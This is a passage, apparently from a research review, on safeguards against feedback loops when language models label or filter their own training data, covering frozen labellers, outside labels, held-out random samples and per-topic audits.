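In preference training, by contrast, traits reliably grew when each round continued from the previous model and trained it to prefer that model's responses to the original model's. The traits mostly stopped growing when each round restarted from the original model. The updated version of *Token Cleaning* also continues from the previous model, so restarting might make it more stable, but nobody has tested this. Restarting isn't enough by itself, because Guo and colleagues restarted in every round and the imbalance still grew through the data.

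### Safeguards

Freezing the labeller is the best-tested way to prevent a loop. All of Rathi and Radford's main results come from frozen labellers. In *Token Cleaning*, the version with a fixed labeller scored lower on average than the version with an updated one, by 1.0 point on the smaller LLaMA and 0.3 on the larger, but it avoided the decline on MMLU. However, a frozen labeller keeps repeating its original errors and can't adapt to new kinds of text.

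A more capable labeller isn't necessarily better. In an experiment with LLaMA-3.2-3B, *Token Cleaning* replaced its fixed reference model with LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored about four points higher on the benchmarks than the original reference. The resulting model averaged 49.0, three points lower than with the original reference and slightly lower than with no cleaning. Most of the difference came from TyDiQA, on which the larger model also did badly. *Token Cleaning* suggests that the larger model may also have been a poor match for the fine-tuning data.

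Another option is to update the labeller but keep adding labels from outside the loop. Taori and Hashimoto's theory supports this, and their experiments with images varied the share of such labels. A developer filtering tokens would need outside labels for only a new sample of the corpus in each round. But outside labels can't compensate for a model that exaggerates strongly. In the gender experiment, raising the share of new labels that came from humans from 20% to 50% lowered the final figure only from 97% to 95%.

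The labels also have to be independent of the loop. Labels from another developer's model may not be, because that model may have trained on text that the first model filtered. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyses two models that train partly on each other's output. It proves that both settle into a stable state if each round includes enough real data, under assumptions that neural networks don't strictly meet. The stable state isn't necessarily a good one. When a model trains only on its own output, having people pick the best outputs steadily brings it closer to their preferences, but when two models interact, more of this selection can leave a model further from those preferences in the long run.

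A developer could also set aside a random sample of the original text and never filter it. If the aim is to select useful text, models can train on this sample so that every subject stays represented. If the aim is to keep out a forget domain, training on the sample would put the unwanted subject back, so the developer would use it only to train and test labellers. None of these studies tests such a sample in a labelling loop. The random baseline in *Token Cleaning*, which keeps a random 60% of tokens, does not test this.

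Auditing the labeller by topic in every round would show which subjects a loop is harming. If errors are independent, about 400 tokens from a topic are enough to measure a wrong-flag rate of 40% to within about five percentage points. Errors on the same page tend to be correlated, so the developer would need more tokens than that.

Guo and colleagues ran the closest test of acting on such measurements, though they tracked difficulty instead of topic. They tried four ways to restore the balance. With eight answers per problem, one of their models averaged 40.98 after five ordinary rounds. Capping the number of answers kept for each problem raised this to 41.78, and repeating the answers to hard problems until every problem appeared equally often raised it to 42.78. Two ways of generating more answers to hard problems gave 42.33 and 42.47. Repetition can't help with problems the model has never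 solved, just as reweighting can't restore a topic that a filter has removed entirely.
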